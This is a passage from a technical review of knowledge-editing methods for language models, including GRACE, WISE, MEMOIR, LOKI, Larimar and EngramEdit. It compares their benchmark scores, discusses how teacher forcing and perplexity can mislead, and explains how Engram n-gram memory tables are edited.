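The averages add another uncertainty, because the same mean can describe results that are quite different for someone correcting biographies. A mean perplexity of 1.25 over 600 edits could come from 600 sentences that each score about 1.25, or from 595 nearly perfect ones at 1.01 and five failures at about 30.

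### Why GRACE fails after ten edits

On Llama 3, GRACE's perplexity is 1.05 after one edit and 71.0 after ten. The one-edit and ten-edit runs cover the same 600 corrections, so the increase is not due to harder corrections.

The jump can't be due to how few numbers GRACE trains per edit, though Wang and colleagues suggest in the WISE paper that this may be why GRACE does poorly on long texts. The score of 1.05 shows that one vector is enough to make Llama 3 favour a whole sentence, and later edits with different corrections leave the old vectors unchanged.

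GRACE's radii were also found to shrink rapidly as edits accumulate, but this should not matter here because the biography test reuses the exact edited prompts. On ZsRE, GRACE's reliability was still 1.00 after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.

A more likely explanation is that the lookup missed even the exact prompts, leaving the model effectively unedited. The evidence comes from *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026), which ran GRACE again alongside DEFER. DEFER uses a trained network instead of a codebook.

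| Editor | Llama 3, 10 edits | 100 | 600 | Mistral 7B, 10 edits | 100 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 71.0 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| DEFER | 68.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

These editors work in different ways but have almost the same perplexities, and both have a locality of 0.99 or 1.00. The simplest explanation is that neither was changing the output, and that about 71 and 32 are the perplexities of the unedited models. However, the WISE paper gives a perplexity of 19.4 for Mistral before editing, not 32. A different way of averaging might explain the gap. A row for the unedited models would settle the question, but the biography tables in the MEMOIR and LOKI papers don't include one.

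GRACE also failed on Mistral in this rerun, going from 1.92 after one edit to 32.1 after ten. So the contrast between Llama 3 and Mistral in the MEMOIR table is probably due to different runs of GRACE, not different models.

The cause may lie in EasyEdit, which all three groups used. The perplexity test feeds the model the prompt and the correction together, so the program has to find where the prompt ends in order to look up the prompt's last token. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, someone has disabled the lines that find this position for the hallucination task.

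Suppose the program sets this position only during an edit. After one edit, the position is still correct when the test begins. After ten edits, it is correct for the tenth prompt but usually wrong for the other nine, so the lookup checks the wrong token and finds no match.

The averages after ten edits and after a hundred are nearly equal. If that were the only cause, the tenth edit should still work, and the average after ten edits should be clearly lower. The same code also resets the position to the end of the input whenever the model generates text, so the tenth edit would fail too if the test generated anything before reaching it. Question answering might not be affected if the program scores generated answers, because the input then ends where the prompt ends.

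This is a conjecture, since the three groups may have run other versions of the code. An engineer could check it by making ten edits and printing, for each one, the token GRACE looks up and the distance to the nearest key.

It would also explain the difference from GPT2-XL, where GRACE had a perplexity of 7.14 after 1,392 edits. The disabled lines name the hallucination task, so they probably date from that experiment and worked there. If so, GPT2-XL's score reflects successful lookups of imperfectly trained vectors, whereas Llama 3 had well-trained vectors that the program failed to find. GRACE's perplexity of 9.57 on Mistral in the WISE paper is harder to interpret, because it could come from weak vectors or from about 55% of lookups succeeding and the rest leaving the model at 19.4.

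### Rephrased biography prompts

None of these papers gives a generalization score for the biographies. The nearest evidence is from ZsRE, where the MEMOIR group made 1,000 edits to Llama 3. Generalization was 0.85 for MEMOIR, 0.64 for WISE and 0.37 for GRACE.

Biographies could be harder for MEMOIR than these short questions. Each prompt repeats the earlier prompts about the same person and adds more text, so their averaged activations, and hence their masks, are probably similar. The exact prompt still selects the right correction because it matches its own mask perfectly. With different wording, the closest mask might belong to a neighbouring sentence, and the model would then apply, for example, the correction about Reynolds's education instead of the one about his birthplace. The existing test can't detect such mistakes.

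### Newer scores, and where Larimar stands

Later editors have not clearly outperformed MEMOIR on this task. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends WISE's design by grouping similar edits, checking them after training, and replacing the side matrix with the most errors. Its reported perplexity on Llama 3 is 1.12 after 120 edits and 1.91 after 500, with a locality of 1.00.

The comparison with older editors is unreliable. GRACE's first two scores, 2.21 and 8.67, are identical to those in the WISE paper for Llama 2, although the WISE paper reports 8.67 after ten edits and this comparison lists it after thirty. Some of the baseline figures therefore seem to come from a different model.

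LOKI changes the model's weights directly instead of using a separate memory. For each edit, it selects the layers that seem most relevant, five in Mistral and seven in Llama 3, and changes only those. To protect the model's existing knowledge, it restricts the changes to the null space of each matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. After 600 edits, perplexity was 1.14 on Llama 3 and 1.13 on Mistral, the lowest in any of these papers. At a perplexity of 1.14, a 25-token sentence has a probability of about 0.04, ten times higher than at MEMOIR's 1.25.

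That improvement came with a drop in LOKI's locality to 0.85 and 0.87, while MEMOIR's stayed at 1.00. Eskandar and colleagues tuned LOKI for the biographies on a separate set of examples, but ran the other editors largely with published settings and did not include MEMOIR. MEMOIR's balance seems better to me for correcting a deployed model, because a slightly less certain biography does less harm than changed answers to unrelated questions.

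Their results also make it uncertain how WISE compares with other methods. On Llama 3 after 600 edits, they measured a perplexity of 263 for WISE, while the MEMOIR paper reports 3.20 with nearly the same listed settings. After one edit, they measured 1.44 and the MEMOIR paper reports 49.3. Until someone explains these gaps, small differences between WISE and its successors are weak evidence of which method is better.

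All of these editors are slower than Larimar. LOKI took 17.6 seconds per biography edit and WISE took 19.9, both on an H200 processor. MEMOIR took about 24 seconds on the older A100. Larimar, also on an A100, took one or two seconds to edit a short fact.

The WISE, MEMOIR, REPAIR and LOKI papers do not include Larimar in their biography tests, so its accuracy is hard to compare with theirs. Its ROUGE-L of 0.72 measures overlap in text the model generated with one correction in memory at a time, and cannot be converted to a perplexity after 600 edits. A fair comparison would require writing the same 600 corrections to Larimar's memory and measuring the perplexity of each. Because the standard memory has only 512 rows, the test would also show how much accuracy Larimar loses when long sentences share space.

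## Tests on verified hallucinations and on freely generated text

The biography scores of GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR are based on perplexity, which can be calculated without having the model write anything, and nobody checked that the edited models had made the mistakes themselves. Other tests address one or both of these gaps, mostly with short answers instead of biographies.

### Accuracy before the edit

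Huang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was already 61.35% accurate on the WikiBio corrections before any editing. ROME raised its accuracy to 95.91%, a gain of about 35 points. Reporting only the final accuracy exaggerates the effect of weak editors most. FT-L, a kind of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights can move, reached 66.70%, which closes only 14% of the gap between 61.35% and 100%.

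The 61.35% is probably the share of tokens that Llama 2 predicted correctly under teacher forcing, including easy ones such as "was" and "in". It can hardly be the share of corrections that the model reproduced in full, because these are whole Wikipedia sentences that a model would rarely reproduce word for word.

Under teacher forcing, a model can get many tokens right without knowing the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from ZsRE, and another model judged that only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. With teacher forcing, Llama 3 correctly predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens on the questions where its answer agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely separates facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. One reason is that the later tokens of a name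 often follow from the earlier ones. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a good guess whatever the question was.

A score after editing therefore means little without the same score for the unedited model.

### HalluEditBench: five questions about one mistake

Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from confirmed mistakes by language models. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped those with several right answers, such as the countries that have diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the rest into questions for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and for each model kept the questions it got wrong. This gave 12,619 to 14,366 mistakes per model, and they used about 2,000 of these for each.

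In one example, Llama 3 gave the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago as Pierrepont Hill instead of El Cerro del Aripo. GPT-4o wrote further questions about each fact so that the benchmark could measure five things.

| Measure | Example | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (reliability) | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
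| Portability | In which mountain range is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital city of Trinidad and Tobago? | The same as before the edit |
| Robustness | A claim that the answer was wrong, then: is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes |

Every model starts at 0% on efficacy, so the score measures only correction. FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer on the tokens of the new answer, had scored 100% on WikiBio but reached only about 60% here on Llama 2 and Mistral. GRACE generally did best of the seven methods, followed by ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without IKE's demonstrations, and then LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L.

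Huang and colleagues tested other questions about the same fact, including rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed ones, and GRACE scored below the unedited model on every type. The unedited model scores above zero because it can guess, and because it sometimes answers one wording correctly and another wrongly. Only ICE improved generalization more than slightly.

The drop in the score means that GRACE intervened on these questions and made the answers worse. GRACE defers when no key is close enough, so the score would have stayed the same if the codebook had missed the questions. A stored value that pushes the model towards "El Cerro del Aripo" will spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question. It should help with a rephrased question, so in those cases the stored value may have garbled the output.

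The locality scores also suggest that GRACE intervened too often. It ranked last on Llama 2 and scored below 40% on the other two models, although every answer would have stayed the same if it had deferred. These locality questions are harder than most because they concern the same subject as the edit, but GRACE should still have deferred on them. Either its radii were too wide for these models, or the program applied the stored values without a working distance test.

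Portability hardly improved with any method, and most edited models did worse than the unedited ones. A model can also answer some portability questions correctly without the edit. Llama 3 gave the founder of Fiat as "Vincenzo" instead of Giovanni Agnelli, and the follow-up questions ask for the founder's nationality, the capital of that country and a famous ancient structure there. A model could reach the correct answers, Italian, Rome and the Colosseum, by reasoning from any Italian founder. Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models may have memorized such answers directly.

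In the robustness test, ROME and MEMIT kept nearly the same score through ten challenges on Llama 3 and Mistral, but GRACE and ICE did not. On Llama 2, every method's score fell sharply. The reason seems clear for ICE, where the edit is a single statement in the prompt and the user denies it. GRACE's result is harder to interpret because the challenge is worded differently from the edited question, so the codebook may have failed on the new wording and not because of the user's pressure. The correct answer in this test is also always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score.

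### What teacher forcing hides

Yang and colleagues also checked whether models had really been wrong, and they changed how the models answer. Their test set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and they counted only those that a model had failed before editing. After single edits to Llama 2, six editors averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

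Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each name is one token, and the edited model's first token is "Albert". Under teacher forcing, the program marks that token wrong, replaces it with "Wilhelm" and has the model predict the next one. The model may then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and score 2/3. In free generation, the model continues from "Albert", probably with "Einstein", and the user gets a false answer.

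The gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores widens as answers get longer. A model that predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, given the correct preceding tokens, scores 0.90 under teacher forcing at any length. If errors are independent, it generates only 59% of five-token answers without a mistake.

Yang and colleagues made four changes to the old tests. They removed teacher forcing, put an instruction before the question, let the model stop by itself, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens. They tested these changes one at a time on 3,000 single edits to Llama 3.

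| Prompt | How the answer is produced and scored | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Question alone | Free generation, cut to the right length, matching tokens | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Question alone | The same, with a judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Question alone | Free generation until the model stops, with a judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
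| With an instruction | Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| With an instruction | Free generation, cut to the right length, matching tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With an instruction | The same, with a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With an instruction | Free generation until the model stops, with a judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

With an instruction in the prompt, WISE's score falls, as expected, from 0.838 with teacher forcing to 0.592 when the model continues from its own tokens. GRACE's score barely falls without teacher forcing if the prompt is the exact question, so its single vector is evidently enough for the model to generate a short answer.

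GRACE fails when the prompt changes. It uses the activation of the last token to look up edits, and the instruction version of the prompt ends in "A:" instead of the question. Its score of 0.412 under teacher forcing is about what a model can get without knowing the answers. Yang and colleagues mainly blame GRACE's collapse on text added after a correct answer. That explains the drop with the original question, from 0.992 to 0.301 once the model decides when to stop. But with the instruction, GRACE scores 0.003 even when the program cuts the output to the right length, so the correct answer was missing in the first place.

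Some of the drop from natural stopping also comes from text that isn't hallucinated. The extra text could be false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", irrelevant, or a repetition of the right answer, which the judge was told to mark as incorrect. The paper doesn't say how often each kind occurred. Someone correcting biographies would care much more about false text than about the other two kinds.

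### GRACE and WISE after a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in sequence. The table shows reliability on QAEdit for Llama 2. In the "full test", the model receives an instruction and generates text freely until it stops on its own, and a judge then assesses the answer.

| Editor | One edit, teacher forcing | One edit, full test | 1,000 edits, teacher forcing | 1,000 edits, full test |
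|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.973 | 0.531 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.114 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.802 | 0.195 |

MEND, which uses a trained network to turn ordinary gradients into edits, stopped working altogether. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% in the full test across three models for every method except FT-M, but that figure seems to include FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3%. FT-M kept the most corrections but badly damaged the models' other answers, with a locality of 0.072 on Llama 2 in the full test. WISE did almost as well on Llama 2 after 1,000 edits as after one, so its main problem there was writing the answers, not remembering the edits.

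GRACE's fall from 0.983 to 0.370 under teacher forcing is suspicious, because later edits with different answers should not change the old entries. After 1,000 edits, it scored 0.371 on rephrased questions, almost the same as on the edited questions, and its locality was 1.000. An unedited model would produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues used EasyEdit, so the lookup fault that probably spoiled GRACE's biography scores on Llama 3 may have affected these results too. The MEMOIR paper reports a reliability of 1.00 for GRACE on ZsRE after 1,000 edits to Llama 3, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.264 on the same dataset and model family.

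Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report similar results on newer models. They made 1,000 edits from MQuAKE-Remastered, a set of counterfactual facts, and 743 from ZsRE. Their editor, GLIME, changes the model's weights. It trains the model on each new fact together with three earlier ones and a pair of better and worse answers to an unrelated request, which helps preserve the model's general writing ability. It also removes the part of each weight change that would interfere with previous edits. These are the reliability scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

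| Editor | MQuAKE, teacher forcing | MQuAKE, free generation | ZsRE, teacher forcing | ZsRE, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | not reported | 0.331 | not reported |
| GRACE | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.021 |
| WISE | 0.479 | 0.193 | 0.379 | 0.073 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.882 | 0.538 |
| GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.915 | 0.670 |

On ZsRE, GRACE scored 0.378 with teacher forcing, compared with 0.331 for the unedited model. On rephrased questions, GRACE scored 0.314 and the unedited model 0.326, so GRACE's codebook did not help there.

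To test free generation, Jung and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the way the model answers. They made edits with unfinished sentences such as "jazz was created in the country of" and tested them with a question in the model's chat format. A lookup on the last token is unlikely to find the edit after that change. GRACE and WISE did poorly even though the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if the target text appeared anywhere in the first 16 tokens, so false additions did not lower the score.

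The model edited with GRACE had the same scores as the unedited model on five tests of general ability. With WISE, the model kept most of its commonsense and science scores, but its reading-comprehension score fell from 0.503 to 0.129 and its instruction-following score from 0.532 to 0.209. WISE's side matrix apparently interfered with prompts unrelated to the edits.

These results make it hard to say how good GRACE is. It intervened on too many questions in HalluEditBench, but seems to have intervened on too few in the two later studies. All three studies show that its behaviour on current models depends heavily on the prompt and the settings. A stored vector can still correct an answer, since it did so almost perfectly when the lookup succeeded.

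### When unchanged answers score badly

Jung and colleagues report a locality of 0.388 for GRACE on ZsRE under teacher forcing, the same score as the unedited model. Their measure checks answers against the dataset, so even an editor that changes nothing is marked down for every mistake the model already made.

Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring misjudges editors more generally. They made 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 in one batch with each of ten methods, not including GRACE. They then compared the usual token accuracy on unrelated questions with a measure that needs no reference answer:

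overlap = number of tokens in both top-k lists / k,

where the two lists contain the k most probable next tokens before and after editing. If four of the top five tokens stay the same, the overlap is 0.8. With k = 1, the average is simply the share of questions for which the most probable next token has not changed.

| Editor | Token accuracy on unrelated questions | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|
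| None | 38.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 39.3% | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% |

AdaEdit has the highest token accuracy on unrelated knowledge of these methods, higher even than the unedited model. Yet it changed the first predicted token for 86% of the questions. Accuracy probably rose because thousands of short ZsRE answers taught the model to answer in that style.

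That explanation also implies that the new measure, though good at detecting change, doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A model that used to begin with "The" and now begins with the answer itself has changed its top token without losing any knowledge. The overlap also covers only the first token, so it would miss a change in a biography that still opens with "He was born in" but then names a different town.

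WISE's good overlap is also less impressive because an editor that hardly changes a model can easily preserve its behaviour. WISE scored 40.6% on the edited ZsRE questions, up from 38.1% before editing, so most of the corrections had not taken effect.

### Articles written after an edit

All of these tests use short answers. Rosati and colleagues had edited models write two articles for each edit, one on its subject and one on a related subject. These articles are closer to biographies. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the related article is about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. The prompts list topics to include, such as the architect or nearby restaurants, but not the facts themselves.

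An edit counted as good if the articles reflected the new fact, kept other facts as they were, and contradicted neither themselves nor each other. A classifier rated 600 passages per method on scales from 1 to 7. It was trained on 7,164 ratings by GPT-4 because human ratings were scarce. Students had rated passages from only 12 edits, and their agreement was 0.348 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after some of them were replaced. Agreement was higher, at 0.55, on whether a passage reflected the edit.

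The ratings for Llama 2, averaged over edits made one at a time, show how an edit can affect the rest of an article.

| Editor | Reflects the edit | Keeps other facts | The two articles agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT made the new fact appear most clearly but lost about 1.5 points on the other facts. Rosati and colleagues call this loss factual drift. In one article, an edit that placed the band Barren Earth in Sydney also changed the band's stated musical style and members.

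Some drift is legitimate, since an edit that moves a tower to Rome must also move it to Italy. But the researchers wrote their own articles as if the edits were true, and human annotators found that these preserved the other facts better than the articles generated with ROME, so the models had changed more than the edits required.

Other articles contradicted themselves or a related article. One stated that Nintendo had created the iPod, and in the next sentence that Apple had. Another described the writer Paul Guimard as a cousin of Groult, while the related article stated that the two were married. Names could also change within an article, from Delon to Deloy to Deloyg. Scoring only the edited fact would miss these errors.

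IKE came closest to a good balance, keeping much of the edit's effect while losing almost nothing elsewhere. It is the only method tested that keeps the correction outside the weights, which is mildly encouraging for memory modules. But IKE supplies the new fact as text, and Rosati and colleagues tested no editor that supplies it as a vector. Even the unedited model scored only 3.5 on keeping facts. Many of the errors in such an article are in statements that nobody has tried to correct.

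### Lower perplexity without better text

Research on retrieval offers a close parallel to the biography scores. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examines a language model with a very large external memory. The memory has an entry for every token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, about 117 million in all. Each entry pairs a vector for the preceding text with the token that came next. Before writing a token, the program finds the entries whose vectors are closest to the current text and mixes their tokens into the model's prediction:

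P = 0.25 × P(retrieval) + 0.75 × P(model).

The memory lowered a small GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.8 to 12.6. The researchers then had the model continue 5,000 passages, with and without retrieval. Three experienced editors compared pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. Retrieval also did not increase the overlap between names in the output and names in the real article (0.14 without retrieval, 0.13 with it), so there was no sign that it reduced invented names.

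Retrieval made the correct token more probable in only 42% of cases. The formula explains how perplexity can fall anyway. No token can lose more than a quarter of its probability, but a token can gain by a large factor. Suppose a passage has ten tokens:

| Tokens | Probability from the model | Probability from retrieval | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.215 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |

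Perplexity falls from 4.55 to 3.56, even though eight of the ten predictions get worse. When the model generates its own text, the output depends on all ten predictions.

Retrieval predictions also became less certain as the model wrote more. The researchers measured the entropy of the retrieval and model predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens, and found that it rose faster for retrieval. They think this happens because the search vector is computed from the text so far. That text starts as a real Wikipedia passage, which resembles the stored ones, but later it is mostly the model's own writing, with its oddities and mistakes, so the nearest stored passages fit less well. They also suspect that retrieval can reinforce an error by finding continuations consistent with it, when the model might otherwise have recovered. They did not test this directly, and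 higher entropy does not prove that the predictions are worse.

The parallel with the editors is limited, because retrieval improved perplexity by only 15%, whereas MEMOIR lowered it on Llama 3 from probably around 70 to 1.25. A reduction that large almost certainly changes the text the model generates, but a difference as small as that between 1.14 and 1.25 may not.

### A missing test of Larimar

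None of these studies tested Larimar. HalluEditBench would suit it well, since the answers are short and Larimar can store each one as a sentence. The yes-or-no and reversed questions would show whether the decoder can use a recalled fact or only complete the stored sentence.

Larimar's biography experiment required the model to write text, but every query came from GPT-3's passage, so the experiment could not detect the kind of decline found with retrieval.

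In a stricter test, Larimar would first write each biography from its opening sentence with no memory. The researchers would correct only the false statements, write those corrections to memory together, and have Larimar write the biography again. It would use the last sentence it generated as the next query and continue without a preset stopping point. Annotators would then check every statement, including those that no correction covered. With several corrections in memory, a poor query could retrieve the wrong fact, and the next query would then contain that mistake.

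## EngramEdit: changing facts in a memory built into the model

GRACE, WISE and Larimar add a memory to an existing decoder. Several 2026 models instead have a memory trained together with the decoder. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call this conditional memory and name their version, built at DeepSeek, Engram. Nine months later, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, used this kind of memory to correct facts without changing the rest of the model.

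### Looking up short word sequences

At every position in a text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. A fixed formula turns each of these sequences, called n-grams, into row numbers in very large tables. Each row holds a learned vector, or embedding. The program joins the rows it finds into one vector e, and the layer adds

gate × We

to the token's activation, where W is a learned matrix and the gate is a number between 0 and 1. The gate is high when e fits the activation, which already reflects the earlier text. In the phrase "Alexander the Great", for example, it opens at the last word.

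Unlike an episodic store, the table has no row that records a particular text. Training shapes each row using every passage in which its words occur, and unrelated sequences can share a row by chance. GRACE and Larimar compute an address from an activation or an encoding, so similar prompts can have similar addresses, but in Engram, changing one word of a sequence leads to an unrelated row.

Because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, the program can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the layer needs them. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed Cheng and colleagues' test models by less than 3%.

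Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to end up in these tables. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory of a 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The memory doesn't seem to have given the model many more facts, though. A model of the same size without Engram scored 48.8 on the trivia test TriviaQA, against 50.7 with it, and 19.2 against 19.4 on PopQA, another factual test.

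Some released models have very large tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the rest of the model, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes 51 billion and 125 billion. Cai and colleagues worked with an earlier model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose tables hold 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built it at the Chinese company Meituan and described it in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). LongCat averages the n-gram vectors with the token's ordinary embedding before the first layer, without a gate.

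### From a new fact to new embeddings

Because the addresses are exact, a rephrased question can miss an edited fact. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote personal facts into the tables of small models and found that the models missed a fact written under one wording when the question ended in different tokens. Writing each fact under several wordings raised recall on rephrased prompts to 96.9%, but someone has to anticipate those wordings.

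EngramEdit has the model produce the wordings itself. An edit takes four steps:

1. LongCat rephrases the edit prompt four times, mainly varying the words just before the subject's name.
2. The program adds one trial vector to the memory's output at the last token of the name, in all five phrasings. It adjusts this vector for up to 25 gradient steps until the model predicts the new answer. A penalty limits changes to how the model continues a neutral prompt such as "Reynolds is a".
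3. For each phrasing, the program lists the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end at the same place.
4. It changes the embeddings of those sequences so that, in every phrasing, the changes add up to roughly the vector found in step 2.

The last step is a least-squares problem, as is Larimar's write, but with a penalty on large changes. It minimizes

Σ_p | Σ_j A_pj u_j − b_p |² + Σ_j λ_j |u_j|².

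Here b_p is the change wanted in phrasing p, u_j is the change to embedding j, and A_pj is 1 if phrasing p uses that embedding and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ_j is larger for short and common sequences, because they also occur in more unrelated text. With the changes and targets stacked as the rows of U and B, and the penalties on the diagonal of Λ, the solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB.

The program solves this once for a batch of 100 edits, so an embedding that several edits share gets a single compromise change.

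Suppose every vector is one number, every word is one token, and the program edits only sequences of two and three words. The phrasings "The birthplace of Reynolds is" and "The home town of Reynolds is" both need a change of 16. They share the embedding for "of Reynolds", and each also has one of its own.

| Penalties | "of Reynolds" | "birthplace of Reynolds" | "town of Reynolds" | Total in each phrasing |
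|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for all three | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.4 for the shared one, 0.1 for the others | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Both solutions come equally close to 16. But "The wife of Reynolds was" also uses the shared embedding, and the heavier penalty halves the unwanted change there, from 10 to 5. The heavier penalty also weakens the edit for new phrasings such as "The native place of Reynolds is", where the change is also 5. "Where was Reynolds born?" gets no change, because none of its sequences ending in "Reynolds" is in the table.

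Cai and colleagues keep the changes in a separate list instead of overwriting LongCat's tables. The list has one vector for each exact sequence, and they add that vector whenever the sequence occurs. The list grows with the number of edits, as GRACE's codebook does, and had 9,253 vectors after 2,000 edits. It resembles an external store whose vectors enter the model through the built-in memory.

### Results on short facts

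Cai and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". They made 2,000 edits in sequence on each of the two standard test sets. They compared EngramEdit mainly with MoEEdit and UnKE, which change weights inside the decoder, and with plain fine-tuning of the n-gram embeddings at the subject's name.

| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
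|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| UnKE | 84.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

EngramEdit's strength is generalization, where it leads the next-best editor by about 30 points on CounterFact and 15 on ZsRE. Much of the CounterFact lead comes from the extra phrasings. Memory fine-tuning rose from 59.1 to 90.7 when it used the same phrasings, and EngramEdit scored 75.0 without them. On ZsRE, memory fine-tuning reached 64.2 with the phrasings, so the way EngramEdit calculates the changes matters more there. Cai and colleagues did not test GRACE, which also often fails on rephrased prompts.

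The exact addresses still cause some failures. About 2% of the rephrased CounterFact prompts contained none of the sequences updated for their fact, and these prompts accounted for half of the generalization failures.

EngramEdit protects unrelated answers less well on ZsRE. In a separate run of 2,000 edits, the model lost about one in eight of the unrelated answers it had originally got right, compared with about one in fourteen with UnKE. Cai and colleagues describe unrelated knowledge as "largely preserved", which is fair for CounterFact but somewhat overstates the ZsRE result.

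None of these scores requires the model to write an answer, and the ZsRE ones use teacher forcing.

### Combining edited facts

The multi-hop test, MQuAKE, does require written answers. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The model then has to name the head of state of Santos's country. Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 such cases and asked the model to answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cases answered correctly.

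| Editor and prompt | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| EngramEdit, written reasoning | 36.9 | 20.1 | 15.1 |
| Best other editor, written reasoning | 12.6 | 4.6 | 9.7 |

Written reasoning helps because it adds words to the text that the lookup can use. Once the model has written that Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom, the country's name can trigger the second edit. Li found that the table alone cannot connect the two facts. Similarly, a model that first wrote that Reynolds was born in Romsey might then give Hampshire as the county, which GRACE's stored vector could not do.

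Even so, EngramEdit answered only about a quarter of the cases correctly with written reasoning. The scoring was also lenient, since a case counted as correct if just one of several versions of its question got a right answer.

### Switching off the updates for one fact

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the new answers come from the memory. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model favoured the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 edited and rephrased prompts. They then disabled some of the updates, leaving the original embeddings in place, and ran the same prompts again.

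| Updates disabled for each fact | Average number disabled | Successful prompts that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Those belonging to the fact | 4.7 | 5,228 of 5,850 |
| Random others, matched in number and sequence length | 4.7 | 0 of 5,850 |

Disabling fewer than five vectors had almost the same effect as disabling all 9,253. Although 622 prompts still succeeded, the model had already favoured the "new" answer on about 640 of the 6,000 prompts before any editing. The remaining successes are therefore not evidence that the edited model has another way to reach the new answer, and removing a fact's updates seems to undo nearly all of the edit.

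The disabling test gives stronger evidence than output overlap, which can also come from facts the decoder already knew or from stock phrases. The test changes only the fact's updates and keeps the prompt and decoder the same, so the updates must cause the difference in the answer. The biography experiment did not include such a comparison.

However, the random control is weaker than it looks. An update has no effect unless its words occur in the text, and randomly chosen updates will rarely match the prompt, so the control was almost guaranteed to find no failures. A stricter control would replace a fact's vectors with equally long ones from another fact, to test whether their content matters and not just their presence.

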